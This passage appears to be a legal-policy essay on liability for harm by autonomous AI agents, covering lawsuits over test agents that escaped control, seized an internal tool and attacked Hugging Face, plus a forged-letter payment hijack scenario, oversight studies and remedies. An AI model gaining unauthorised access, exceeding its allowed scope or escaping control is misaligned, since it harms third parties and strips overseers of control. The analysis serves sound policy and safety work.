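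Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the complaint. LASST alleges that the agents had reached the internet by 26 May through an internal software tool and took administrator control of that tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. On 10 and 11 July, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

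Those two days in July are probably the most damaging part for OpenAI. If it knew that agents had misused the tool but still restarted the tests without closing the gap, it will struggle to argue that the later attack was unforeseeable. It might answer that it had fixed the faults it knew about and that the agents found new ones.

LASST relies on California's computer-crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to do so. It alleges that OpenAI's staff acted with actual knowledge or wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint also cites evidence that some agents recognised their actions as out of scope and unethical. An agent's reasoning probably cannot count as its developer's knowledge, so what people at OpenAI knew will matter more. The law on autonomous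 harm prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST must still prove knowledge.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) points out that the federal hacking law raises a similar question. In the Amazon case, the appeals court treated the user as the one who accessed the website. No customer had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, so it is easier to argue that OpenAI itself was the user.

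LASST must also prove that it was harmed, because Hugging Face has not sued. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the breach. That may be enough to show harm, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access and does not seek damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

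On 16 November, California filed its own broader case. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own safety policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation.

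The complaint argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising safeguards that it did not follow. If the court accepts this claim, states could enforce companies' published safety policies as promises. That might make companies follow their policies more carefully or write vaguer ones.

Both cases are at an early stage in San Francisco Superior Court, and neither would compensate people who lose money to a hijacked agent. Any civil penalties in the state's case would go to public funds. A ruling on what OpenAI should have foreseen could help a later claimant, but a ruling about a dangerous experiment would apply only loosely to a product that a customer chose to use.

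### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus for a stock market listing that customers and users could sue over the actions of rogue agents and that the legal framework was uncertain, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Anthropic tightly limits its liability to users, but it said these caps might not be "enforceable or adequate", as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports. It also said it was unclear whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service, and when they bind the person who deployed it.

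Reuters reported the warning on 30 September, and Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. Companies list even remote risks in these documents so that shareholders cannot later complain that they weren't told. The warning is not an admission that Anthropic would lose such a case, but it does show that the company's lawyers see the same open questions a user's lawyer would raise.

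Regulators have only hinted at who is responsible when an agent does harm. In September, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that responsibility would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result they could not foresee. The commission has an open inquiry involving Anthropic, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026).

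### Whether users can protect themselves by watching

A developer facing any of these claims is likely to reply that the user should have supervised the agent. If a court agrees, it can reduce the damages or award none.

The best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from software developers, who should be good at it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used agents professionally. Twelve used them every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

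The developers supervised their agents by setting limits before starting, working out a plan with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They found code written by agents difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, and the study is too small to measure how often supervision fails. But the participants were unusually skilled, so most people would probably do worse. Someone paying bills also has no quick way to check whether an account number belongs to the savings bank, whereas a developer can run tests.

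The four kinds of supervision are not equally useful in the case of the stolen savings. Reviewing the result reveals the theft only after the money has gone. Watching the agent helps only if the user is at the screen and recognises the payment as wrong within seconds. Agreeing on a plan may also fail, because "pay the amount due to the savings bank" sounds fine. Setting limits beforehand works much better, because a user who connects only a current account holding £300 cannot lose £8,000.

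Anthropic says that users can approve plans and adjust permissions, and that its models are built to pause before high-impact actions. But a model may not pause if it has accepted a forged letter as genuine.

It would be reasonable to hold users responsible for the limits they choose, as long as the developer makes the choice clear and sets a safe default. Blaming them for missing one forged payment among dozens of genuine ones is much less reasonable. A developer that advertises an agent as a way to stop thinking about bills should not be able to argue that the customer should have checked each one.

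### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to make developers report incidents in which agents cause harm. The new American state laws require this only for the most serious incidents involving frontier models. A wider rule would reveal which faults recur and help victims prove that a developer knew of them. The strongest objection is that such a rule would discourage honesty. LASST built much of its complaint on OpenAI's own technical report, so other companies may now investigate less or write less down. A partial answer is the American rule for aviation, which bars crash investigators' findings on probable cause from lawsuits for damages but lets victims use the underlying facts.

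Platform duties would require model suppliers and agent stores to check the agents they support. Both have money and technical staff, and a store could run a forged-letter test on every agent that handles payments. But strict checks could drive developers to share agents by direct link or switch to models that run on users' own computers, and would also give a few large companies more power to exclude competitors. Limiting the duty to agents that can spend money would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

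Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would ensure that someone could pay. If one user in 5,000 loses £8,000 a year, the average cost is only £1.60 per user. But the losses may come all at once. A single new attack could work on every agent that uses the same model, and 10,000 simultaneous thefts of £8,000 would cost £80 million. Insurers have little past data for estimating how likely that is, and some already exclude AI from their cover. Requiring insurance now might make it illegal for most independent developers to release an agent that handles money.

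A safe harbour would limit a small developer's liability if the developer had carried out a short list of checks, such as setting a spending limit and confirming new payees. This would give developers who now skip review a reason to do some. But it would leave victims without compensation when a developer had followed the list and the agent still failed, and a fixed list would soon be out of date as new attacks appeared. A compensation fund would make the safe harbour fairer to victims, but the fund would need financing.

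Shared test tools, such as the mock email service that Zhang and colleagues propose, would cost developers the least. The main objection is that a public test becomes a poor measure once people build agents to pass it, and attackers can study it too. A tool that kept some attacks secret and replaced them regularly would stay useful longer, but it would need permanent staff.

AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) also describes identifiers that link an agent to a responsible person, and ways to reverse what agents do. Identifiers would help most with anonymous developers, but websites could use them to block agents they dislike. Reversal would be the most direct help for someone who has lost savings, but it could also let dishonest buyers take back payments for goods they have received. A 24-hour delay on an agent's first payment to a new payee would avoid most of this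 abuse, because the money would still be in the account during that time, and most electricity bills can wait a day.
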